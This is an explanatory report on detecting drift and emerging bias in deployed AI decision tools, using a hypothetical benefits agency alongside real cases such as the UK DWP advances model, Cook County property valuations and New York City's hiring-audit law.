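When label shift raises the base rate of errors, precision rises too, which can make a tool look better. A flagged application is then more likely to contain an error, so P(y|x) has also changed. The three kinds of drift therefore overlap. Terms also vary between researchers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, notes that many researchers call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. An agency that buys a "drift monitor" should ask which of these changes it tracks.

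### Why inputs cannot reveal every change

The agency sees an application's contents at once but may wait weeks to learn whether it contained an error. Monitoring only the inputs is therefore faster, but it would miss the effect of the lodger rule. When the rule takes effect, the same kinds of forms arrive as the day before, and the tool gives them the same scores and flags the same share. Every statistic calculated from x, including the tool's confidence, stays the same as long as P(x) does.

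*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) derives this limit from the rule that P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). Without outcomes, an evaluator can observe only P(x).

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the limit of monitoring without outcome data on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through the US company Lending Club. When he changed the relation between inputs and outcomes but left the inputs alone, his four monitors did not change at all. This result follows from logic, so the test only confirms the limit, but it is a good answer to a vendor who promises to detect any loss of accuracy without outcome data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, points out that such a promise always rests on added assumptions.

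In practice, concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, and the agency may know about it beforehand. For example, a new benefit rule has a start date, so before then the agency can have staff apply the rule to a sample of old applications and test the tool against their decisions.

### Comparing new applications with old ones

Banks have monitored inputs for years because they may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) review in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The analyst divides an input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share when the model was built:

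PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here is the calculation for applicants' rent in two invented months:

| Rent | Old share | Share in March | Contribution | Share in June | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 | | 0.24 |

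By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. Solozobov describes another common rule, which raises an alarm at 0.2. June's result would set off the alarm at 0.2 but not the one at 0.25. Du Pisanie and colleagues say such rules are difficult to justify statistically. A small office that used ten equal bins and received only 100 applications a month would see a PSI above 0.1 in about a third of months even if nothing had changed.

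The PSI also doesn't measure how much the model relies on an input. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, built a model to predict which patients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss MRI appointments. The recorded reason for the appointment was the model's most predictive input, and patients with no recorded reason were more likely to miss theirs. The share of patients with no recorded reason fell from about 14% to between 5% and 6%. If the hospital had sorted patients into two bins, with and without a reason, the PSI would have been about 0.09, which counts as stable.

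A two-sample test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both groups came from the same population. One version, the permutation test, pools the old and new applications, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another common choice, compares the shares of old and new applicants paying no more than each level of rent and measures the largest gap between them. With 10,000 applications in each group, a gap of two percentage points is already significant at the 5% level, although it may make no difference to the tool. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

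Testing one input at a time misses changes in how inputs combine. Rents and incomes might each have the same distribution as last year while far more low earners now have high rents. A classifier test can find this. The agency labels last year's applications "old" and this month's "new", trains a simple model to tell them apart, and tests it on 2,000 applications it has not seen, half from each group. If nothing has changed, the model should be right about half the time, and accuracy above about 52% would be unlikely by chance. The analyst can then check which inputs the model used, since the difference is sometimes trivial, such as a new version number on the form. A poor classifier may miss a real change, and even a perfect one would not detect the lodger rule.

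### Following the errors themselves

Once outcomes are known, the agency can monitor mistakes directly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations that would look harmless in any single week. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, cites several earlier uses of the method on medical AI.

The tool's expected share of wrong flags is 59%, since its precision is 41%. The agency decides to ignore deviations of up to 2 points, and to raise an alarm if the running total exceeds 10. Each week it calculates:

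new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's percentage of wrong flags − 59 − 2)

| Week | Wrong flags | Difference from 61% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 66% | +5 | 8 |
| 4 | 67% | +6 | 14, alarm |

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long good spell does not delay the alarm when things go wrong.

The number of flags staff recheck each week strongly affects how often this alarm goes off by chance. If the tool has not changed and staff recheck all of the roughly 360 flags it raises each week, a false alarm should occur only once in several decades. If they recheck 100, one will occur about every 30 weeks. In both cases, a sudden rise from 59% to 64% would take about four weeks to detect on average.

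A CUSUM chart is slow to detect changes smaller than its allowance. With 360 flags a week, it would take nearly three years on average to detect a permanent rise to 60%. The chart also needs a trustworthy target. If the 59% target came from an unusually easy pilot, the alarm will sound soon after launch even though the tool hasn't deteriorated.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no target. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a set amount, it reports a change and discards the older results. In the basic version, for n₀ older and n₁ newer results, n in total, that amount is:

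√[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n ÷ δ)]

Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With δ at 5% and 1,000 flags in each part, the share of wrong flags has to change by 11 points before ADWIN detects it. With 4,000 in each part, about 11 weeks' worth, a 6-point change is enough. The window grows while the share is stable, so ADWIN becomes sensitive to smaller changes. After it discards the older results, ADWIN measures new changes only against the tool's worse performance, so the agency should also keep comparing the tool with its original baseline.

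### Ranking well, predicting badly

The systems in Kopanitsa's study each produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. System A predicted which inpatients would deteriorate, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

Kopanitsa measured AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 on it. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated relative to low ones.

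| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, Systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates became unreliable. This matters wherever a fixed score triggers an action, because the number of patients above the threshold can change even if the ranking does not. System D fits Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration fails first less well, because its AUROC also fell early.

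Some of the early decline may reflect how hospitals choose models rather than drift. They choose models that did well in validation, and some of those did well partly by chance. This does not easily explain why all four kept declining after the first six months. The study covers one organisation and excludes systems whose owners retrained them, so it cannot show how common such decline is elsewhere.

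*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) gives a more concrete example of the same problem. The simulation took a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from the next six years. Its average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 in training to 0.875. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore have missed that the model's forecasts of the beds needed each day had become less accurate. They were almost exact on the training data but wrong by an average of 7.4 beds on the later data.

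### When outcomes are late, missing or changed by the system

In Kopanitsa's study, staff learned within one to three days whether one of system A's patients had gone to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis for system C took two to eight weeks. Solozobov puts the usual wait in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days.

If the agency's investigations take six weeks, its CUSUM alarm for week four will sound in week ten. If 67% of flags are still wrong during those six weeks, the tool will wrongly flag about 170 more people than it would have at 59%. To shorten the delay, an experienced caseworker could recheck a random sample of flags within days.

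Early results can also be misleading. Suppose simple investigations close within two weeks and find an error 60% of the time, while difficult ones take eight weeks and find one 30% of the time. Each month's precision will seem to start at 60% and fall as the difficult investigations close. The agency should compare months at the same age, such as eight weeks after the flags.

Another option is to track a substitute outcome that arrives sooner. Dolin and colleagues mention hospitals that use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90, and warn that such substitutes can themselves become less reliable. The agency could use caseworkers' first impressions if it keeps checking them against finished investigations. It learns the outcomes of unflagged applications only by checking them, so the random recheck it began before the pilot has to continue after launch.

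Faults in the data supply are visible the same day. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data were the most useful early signals in the two acute-care systems, and tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly related to that loss. These associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline, but counting blank fields takes very little effort. If the agency's link to payroll records fails and the share of applications without income data jumps from 3% to 15%, staff should be alerted by that afternoon.

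Staff overrides were a much weaker signal than missing inputs. For system A, the standardised association with calibration was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.07 for alert acknowledgements and overrides, and the second interval included zero. The agency should still watch overrides, because caseworkers know things that are not in x. If they hear about the lodger rule and start to overrule the tool on applications with lodgers, their overrides may be the first sign of concept drift, although this study could not test that. A sudden rise in overrides, or a cluster in one kind of case, is a good reason to recheck a sample.

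A system can also change the outcome it predicts. At the Zurich hospital, McMahon and colleagues first ran their model silently for 13 months. Its AUROC was 0.61 in that period, compared with 0.65 in validation. Staff then phoned 274 high-risk patients to remind them of their appointments and did not call another 460, who served as a comparison group. The calls made no measurable difference, as 21.9% of the patients who were called and 22.0% of those who were not missed their appointments.

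If the calls had halved the number of missed appointments, only about 11% of the phoned patients would have missed theirs, and the model would have appeared half as precise as it was. The group that was not phoned would still have shown the model's true precision, but an organisation that acts on every prediction has no such group.

Retraining can create a similar problem at the agency. If the vendor updates the tool using only completed investigations, the tool learns mainly from applications it flagged. A type of error it has always missed will rarely enter the new training data, and the tool's precision may look fine for years. The tenth of applications that the agency keeps on the old process can help, because people chose which of those to investigate without the tool.

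### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the agency tests 20 inputs for drift every month at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the inputs are independent, it will have at least one false alarm in 64% of months, and about 12 false alarms a year. Separate tests for each office or group of applicants will produce more false alarms, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. At 0.25% per input, a false alarm occurs in about one month in 20, but a real change has to be larger to trigger an alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods usually lose less sensitivity when an organisation runs many monitors.

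They also suggest testing only for a decline large enough to matter. The agency would first decide how large a drop in performance it can accept, and the test would raise an alarm only if the evidence shows a larger one. This limit works like the non-inferiority margin in the pilot, except that the agency now needs evidence that the tool is bad. With few outcomes, a bad tool could therefore stay in use for a long time without an alarm.

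Input tests are best for deciding where to look. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods based on input changes often raise false alarms over harmless shifts, and proposes an algorithm designed to ignore them. The agency can address the problem with less effort by rechecking 400 flags whenever an input alarm sounds, enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Only a bad result from that recheck would activate the triggers for a pause or rollback.

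### Language models can change without notice

A language model rented from a vendor may change even if the agency does nothing, whereas a statistical model on the agency's own server stays the same until somebody replaces it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that vendors can update the model, its safety rules or the computers it runs on while customers keep using the same address. After an update, the model may be less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or return answers in a format that other software cannot read.

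*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to stay on a fixed one. Two published a list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same across ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine companies gave customers a way to verify that the model answering them was the one described in the published safety tests.

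Six of the nine also had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. An agency should therefore get written permission to test the model regularly, along with a fixed version and notice of its retirement.

Outsiders can sometimes detect unannounced changes to model services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers for over four months. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared 24 replies with the next 24 and looked for unusually large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services.

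Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. None of the providers contacted confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. Checking this way costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour. But it works only if the provider returns probabilities, and it cannot show whether the answers got better or worse. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids most of this uncertainty but has to maintain the model itself.

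The vendor is only one source of change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also lists edits to the prompt template, the standing instructions sent with each request, and changes to the documents a model consults. Users also change what they submit. Caseworkers may start pasting in whole letters instead of typing short questions, and applicants may write those letters with AI. Free text has no natural bins, but the agency can track simpler quantities such as length, language, topic and the share of requests the model refuses.

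### Rerunning a fixed test

The most direct check is to rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule and after every known change. The 2,000 rechecked applications that the agency used to compare tools would work well if the contract forbids the vendor from training on them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends combining such a set with fresh cases. Fresh cases are needed because the old set doesn't cover new kinds of applicants, and its answers go out of date when the rules change.

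*RADE* also defines a simple measure of drift between two versions, the share of cases where the outcome changes, for example from "flag" to "do not flag". It can reveal changes that average accuracy hides. If a new version corrects 50 mistakes but makes 50 others, its accuracy stays the same, but 100 of the 2,000 outcomes, or 5%, have changed. Staff should read those 100 cases. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so a model that still flags an application but now gives a false reason would show zero drift.

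Some outcomes will change even if the model has not, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so a change of 5% could be normal. Before launch, the agency should run its set twice on the same version to measure this variation. Real changes can be large. In another study the paper cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

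Summaries and letters have no single right answer to check against, and people cannot read thousands of them a week. Many organisations therefore use a second language model as a grader, which adds its own errors. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad summaries but also rejects 5% of good ones. If 4% of the agency's summaries are bad, the grader will reject 8.4% of all summaries (0.9 × 4% + 0.05 × 96%), and more than half of those will be good. If the share of bad summaries doubles to 8%, the rejection rate rises only to 11.8%.

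The agency can correct for this if people regularly grade a random sample of both accepted and rejected summaries:

true share of bad summaries = (share rejected − share of good ones rejected) ÷ (share of bad ones rejected − share of good ones rejected)

The first set of figures gives (8.4% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 4%. The correction fails if the grader itself drifts. If an update leads it to reject 9% of good summaries instead of 5%, the share of all summaries it rejects will rise from 8.4% to 12.2%, although the summaries are as good as before. The agency should keep the grader on a fixed version and test it on summaries that people have graded.

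### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

Methods for monitoring a simple yes/no tool are decades old, but there is much less agreement on how to monitor newer systems. The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published as AI 800-4 in March 2026, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

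The report treats drift as a barrier, or known obstacle, to monitoring functionality. One workshop participant asked "How to detect when a model becomes stale?", and others pointed to the lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The report also identifies related gaps, or areas that have had too little attention. Organisations have no established way to set baselines and thresholds, and no systematic tools for comparing models. Participants also found it hard to keep up with vendors' frequent releases.

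The report records experts' views and does not measure how often these problems occur. It also focuses on generative AI, so parts of it are too pessimistic for a tool like the agency's, which makes one kind of prediction that an investigator can later check.

Its other relevant barrier, fragmented logging, fully applies to the agency. The tool's score may be on the vendor's server, the caseworker's decision in the case system, the investigator's finding in a separate database and the appeal in a legal file. Unless all four records include the same application number, along with the date and the tool's version, nobody can calculate the share of wrong flags for a given week. Before launch, the agency can pick 50 flags from the pilot and try to trace each one from the tool's score to the final outcome.

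## Detecting bias after launch

A tool can become less fair without setting off an alarm that tracks its average performance. The benefits agency's tool raises 1,560 flags a month, and about 59% of them are wrong. Suppose 100 of those flags concern one small group of applicants, and the share of wrong flags in that group rises to 66%. Seven more people a month are wrongly flagged, but the overall share rises by less than half a point. The agency's CUSUM alarm ignores rises of up to 2 points, so it is very unlikely to catch this one.

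### How a fair system becomes unfair

The mix of applicants can change. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 9% of correct applications from employees and 20% of those from the self-employed. During the pilot, self-employed people submit a tenth of the correct applications in each of two ethnic groups, so the tool wrongly flags 10.1% in both. A year later, delivery work has become common in one group, and self-employed people submit four tenths of its correct applications. The tool now wrongly flags 13.4% of that group's correct applications, which is 1.33 times the other group's rate. This breaks the agency's limit of 1.2, although the tool treats every application as before.

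Caseworkers create a gap between groups if they follow the tool more readily for some people than for others. For example, the tool might flag 10% of correct applications in each of two groups. If caseworkers dismiss 30% of those flags in the first group but only 10% in the second, investigators will pursue 7% of correct applications in the first group and 9% in the second. The agency therefore has to compare the groups both after the tool's flag and after the caseworker's decision.

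Past decisions also affect the data used to train the next version. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 80 errors. If the agency investigates 100 people from the first group and 150 from the second, and 40% of investigations find an error, it will record 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. If a vendor retrains the tool on those records and counts everyone else as correct, the tool will wrongly rate the second group as riskier than the first and will probably flag even more of its members.

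Updates can widen a gap even when they improve the average. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on US veterans' operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models, with and without updates, on almost 1.6 million operations from the next ten years. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. Updating it helped both groups but didn't close the gap. For readmission, updates returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size.

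The pneumonia model's risk estimates had deteriorated mainly for men, which narrowed the gap between its results for the two sexes. The updates then helped men more, and the gap returned. About 91% of the patients were men, so an update that improves the average mostly improves results for men. None of these models guided real care, so the study could not measure how staff reactions might add to such gaps.

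### A tax model in a moving market

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, followed a system in real use that estimates home values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county revalues each of its parts every three years and mostly carries the values forward in between. It had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. It introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

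Liu measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changed as homes became more expensive. In Chicago before the reform, if one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio was about 26% lower. The reform cut this gap to about 14%. The estimate is statistically borderline in one of Liu's two main versions (p = 0.08), and the county changed its data and review practices at the same time, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

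In the southern suburbs, the corresponding gap fell from about 27% to 23% while the 2017 values were still in force. By 2022, prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and risen by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth, so the old values had become less excessive for cheap homes. The new model, introduced in 2023, had no detectable effect on the gap. Price growth had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, and the model set values there too high.

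The model showed a benefit in Chicago but not in the suburbs, so an audit of either area alone would have been misleading. Liu concludes that auditors should run checks when the market moves instead of on fixed dates. For the benefits agency, that means comparing groups again whenever the applicants, the benefit rules or the tool change, and also every quarter in case a change goes unnoticed.

### A fraud model in live use

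The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances, early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. An employee then approves or refuses each flagged request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups over a year of live use:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
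|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

DWP regards it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below it, because the model then flags a group more often only where it finds more fraud. But the figures can also be used to compare how often the model flags innocent people in each group. The share of a group wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. Flags on non-UK nationals were no more likely to be right, so the model was at least 2.27 times as likely to flag one of them wrongly. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure is at least 2.8.

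DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it. One point in favour of keeping it running is that a flag did little harm to people whose requests staff approved, since their median delay was one day. However, the problem was not new. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* had reported weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal check in February 2024 had also found significant disparities for every characteristic it covered.

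### When a group is small

Whether the benefits agency can distinguish 66% wrong flags from 59% depends on the number of flags. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 100 flags in the small group and 1,460 among everyone else, z is about 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The true difference could plausibly range from 3 points in the small group's favour to 17 points against it. After six months at the same rates, z is about 3.5 and the range is 3 to 11 points against the small group, so chance is no longer a convincing explanation.

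Combining several months of data solves the problem but delays detection. During a six-month wait, the tool wrongly flags 42 more people in the small group than it would at 59%. The agency needs about four months of flags for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group, so staff should recheck all 100 of its flags and only a sample of the rest. Rechecking 400 of the other 1,460 flags lowers z only from 1.43 to 1.31 and leaves staff with 1,060 fewer files to read each month.

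Even a national system can produce too few cases to check for bias against small groups. DWP told MPs that, over three years, staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by its model. A group that accounted for 1% of those refusals would have about 23 confirmed cases a year.

### When there are many groups

Testing 12 groups multiplies false alarms, just as testing many inputs for drift does. The agency can again divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, but the small group's seven-point gap would then take nearly seven months to detect instead of four.

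The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. The analyst ranks the 12 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/12 of 5%, the second with 2/12 of 5%, and so on. The largest p-value below its own limit counts as an alarm, along with every smaller one. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.007 and 0.011 and the rest are above 0.1, this method raises three alarms, while the simple correction raises one. The agency accepts that, on average, up to 5% of its alarms will be false. In their exploratory study, Davis and colleagues took the simpler approach of using a 1% level throughout, which reduces false alarms without controlling their total.

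Pooling groups gives larger numbers, but it can hide the problem. If 66% of flags are wrong in one group and 52% in another of the same size, a combined "other" category shows 59%. Partial pooling keeps the groups separate and moves each one's estimate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

The value of k depends on how much groups usually differ. If they typically differ from the overall rate by about four points, k is about 150. The small group's 66% then becomes 62% after one month and 65% after six. This prevents overreaction to a bad month, but a group that really is treated worse will look almost normal at first.

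*FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that charts fairness between groups over time, so that staff can easily see violations. Checking such a chart every day carries the same risk of false alarms as repeated checks in a pilot. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides some monitors whose error bounds hold simultaneously at all times, and others with a weaker guarantee that covers each moment separately.

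### Errors among people nobody flagged

To find out whether the tool misses more errors in one group than another, the agency depends on its random recheck of unflagged applications. If the tool performs as advertised, 160 of the 8,440 it leaves unflagged each month contain errors, or 1.9%. An audit of 200 will find about four. Each error found represents about 42 applications, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. With four found, the true number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 46 to 425, and the tool's sensitivity anywhere from 60% to 93%. Useful answers take much larger audits:

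| Question | Unflagged applications to recheck |
|---|---|
| What share contain errors, to within half a point? | About 2,900 |
| Is one group's share twice another's (3.8% and 1.9%)? | About 1,200 from each group |
| Is it one and a half times as high (2.85% and 1.9%)? | About 4,000 from each group |

At an hour each, the 2,400 rechecks for the second question would take one caseworker about a year and a half. A small group may also have too few applications to complete the rechecks quickly. If the group with 100 flags a month also has about 540 unflagged applications a month, staff would have to recheck every unflagged one for more than two months. This fairness check would itself subject that group to far more scrutiny than the others. To limit the harm, staff can recheck the files without contacting applicants or delaying payments.

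DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that its model rated as low risk, mixed with an equal number rated high risk. Staff do not see the rating or learn that the model sent the request. Hiding this is good design because DWP counts a flag as right if an employee refuses the request, and employees who knew about the flag might refuse more readily. DWP's published comparison of groups still covers only who gets flagged and how often the flags are right, so it does not show whose fraud the model misses.

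Some organisations already pay for a sample that they could also use to check for bias. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error by sampling claims for benefits that make up 91% of its spending. Recording each person's group in such a sample costs much less than starting a new audit, but a sample large enough to estimate a national total may still contain few people from a small group.

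### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published no results by sex or ethnicity because it lacked the data. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and the response rate among claimants flagged by the model was below that.

A threshold like this is sensible because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 66% of a group's flags are wrong, but only 60% of the wrongly flagged people fill in the survey, compared with 80% of the correctly flagged people. Among those who respond, 59% of flags will be wrong, the same as outside the group, so the survey will miss the gap. The group's overall response rate in this example is 67%. Reminders and a clear promise that caseworkers will never see the answers may raise the response rate,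 but they take staff time, and some people will still not trust the promise.

A cheaper option is to use a proxy, such as ethnicity estimated from surnames and postcodes, but errors in the estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of correct applications in one group and 16% in another of equal size, and the proxy puts 80% of each group in the right category. The measured gap would be 3.6 percentage points instead of six. If the second group makes up only 6% of applicants, most people the proxy assigns to it belong to the first, and the measured gap falls to about 1.1 points. DWP looked for direct proxies for the missing characteristics and found none.

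A proxy can also be what the evaluator wants to measure. Liu used the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods instead of owners' ethnicity, because in a segregated housing market a valuation model is likely to treat whole areas unfairly.

The agency could instead ask a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, to match case numbers with its own records and return only totals for each group. Amsterdam used a similar arrangement when it ran journalists' tests on records the journalists could not see. The agency would need a legal agreement and might wait months for results. The third party may also withhold small counts to protect privacy, and some people will have no matching record.

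The law limits all of these methods. UK and EU data-protection rules treat ethnicity, religion and health as special categories, so an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use them, whereas sex and age are ordinary personal data. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows some use of special-category data to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people. Using a proxy may not avoid these rules, because a guess about someone's ethnicity can itself be special-category data. The agency should get legal advice before it collects or infers anything, and keep group data away from caseworkers.

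### Changing only the name

An evaluator testing a language model can work around missing data by using invented applicants. In a paired-prompt test, the evaluator gives the model the same application twice, changing only the name or a stated group. Suppose the agency runs 500 pairs and the model's recommendation differs in 30 of them. If names made no difference, about half of those 30 should go against each set of names. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.016).

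The test takes a few hours once somebody has written realistic applications, and the agency can repeat it after every update. The agency should also run pairs of identical applications to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. Using many names for each group helps, since a single name may also suggest age or social class.

But a model can pass this test and still make unfair decisions. Real applicants from different groups differ in more than their names. If people in one group more often have several employers, and the model misclassifies several payslips as undeclared income, it will wrongly flag that group more often, whatever names are on their forms. The test also does not check whether either answer is right, or whether caseworkers follow the same advice equally for both names.

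DWP's fraud model, which is not a language model, shows the limit of paired tests. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains why the UK watchdog for EU citizens' rights closed an inquiry into the model. DWP had shown the watchdog confidential information indicating that nationality "or similar" was not one of the model's risk factors. If so, the model would pass a paired test perfectly, because changing the nationality on a request would not change the score. It nevertheless flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. DWP's assurance is useful evidence against direct discrimination, but it does not explain that gap.

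### Who appeals, and who does not

Complaints and appeals can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, an applicant may point out that the tool misreads a particular kind of payslip, and staff can then search for everyone with that kind of payslip. The IMA likewise uses complaints to look for systemic problems.

Counting appeals to compare groups is much riskier. The agency's tool wrongly flags 66 people a month in the small group and 861 among everyone else. If 3% of those in the small group appeal, compared with 10% of the others, the agency will receive about 2 appeals from the small group and 86 from everyone else. Those appeals amount to 2% of all flags in the small group and 6% in the rest, so the group with the higher rate of wrong flags appears to have a rate a third as high as everyone else's.

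Liu cites research showing that lower-income and Hispanic homeowners are the least likely to appeal against their property tax valuations. People may not know that they can appeal, or may lack the time, language skills or confidence to challenge an official. Rejected job applicants often cannot tell whether software played any part in the decision.

The success rate of appeals has a similar weakness, because a group whose members appeal only when they have overwhelming evidence will win more often. To learn what the appeals data miss, the agency can phone a random sample of flagged people and ask whether they thought the flag was wrong and, if so, why they did or did not appeal. A hundred calls a month might take one caseworker a week. Clearer letters and free help with appeals would make the figures more representative but also bring in more appeals, so managers should not treat the increase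 as a sign that the tool has got worse.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also tell applicants about the tools. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

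The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. It doesn't have to check whether the tool rejected good candidates, so a tool could select men and women at equal rates and still make many more mistakes about women. The law also applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. Employers can avoid the audit by giving that role to managers, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. A manager with 500 applications and time to read only 20 may still rely heavily on the tool's ranking.

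In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city's consumer and worker protection department did little proactive enforcement and did not review the bias audits adequately. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive under a new commissioner, though this describes its enforcement in general rather than of this law specifically.

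The Comptroller examined enforcement and did not measure whether hiring became fairer, so there is still little evidence that the audits helped applicants. A low number of complaints would not be good evidence either, because of the faults in how the department handled them. The yearly timetable is also a weakness, because an employer that starts recruiting for a different kind of job a month after its audit may use the tool on very different applicants for eleven months before anyone has to check it again.

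An employer that wants to know more than the law requires could interview a small random sample of the people its tool ranks low. This takes interviewers' time, but without it the employer has no direct evidence of how many good candidates the tool rejects or which groups they come from.

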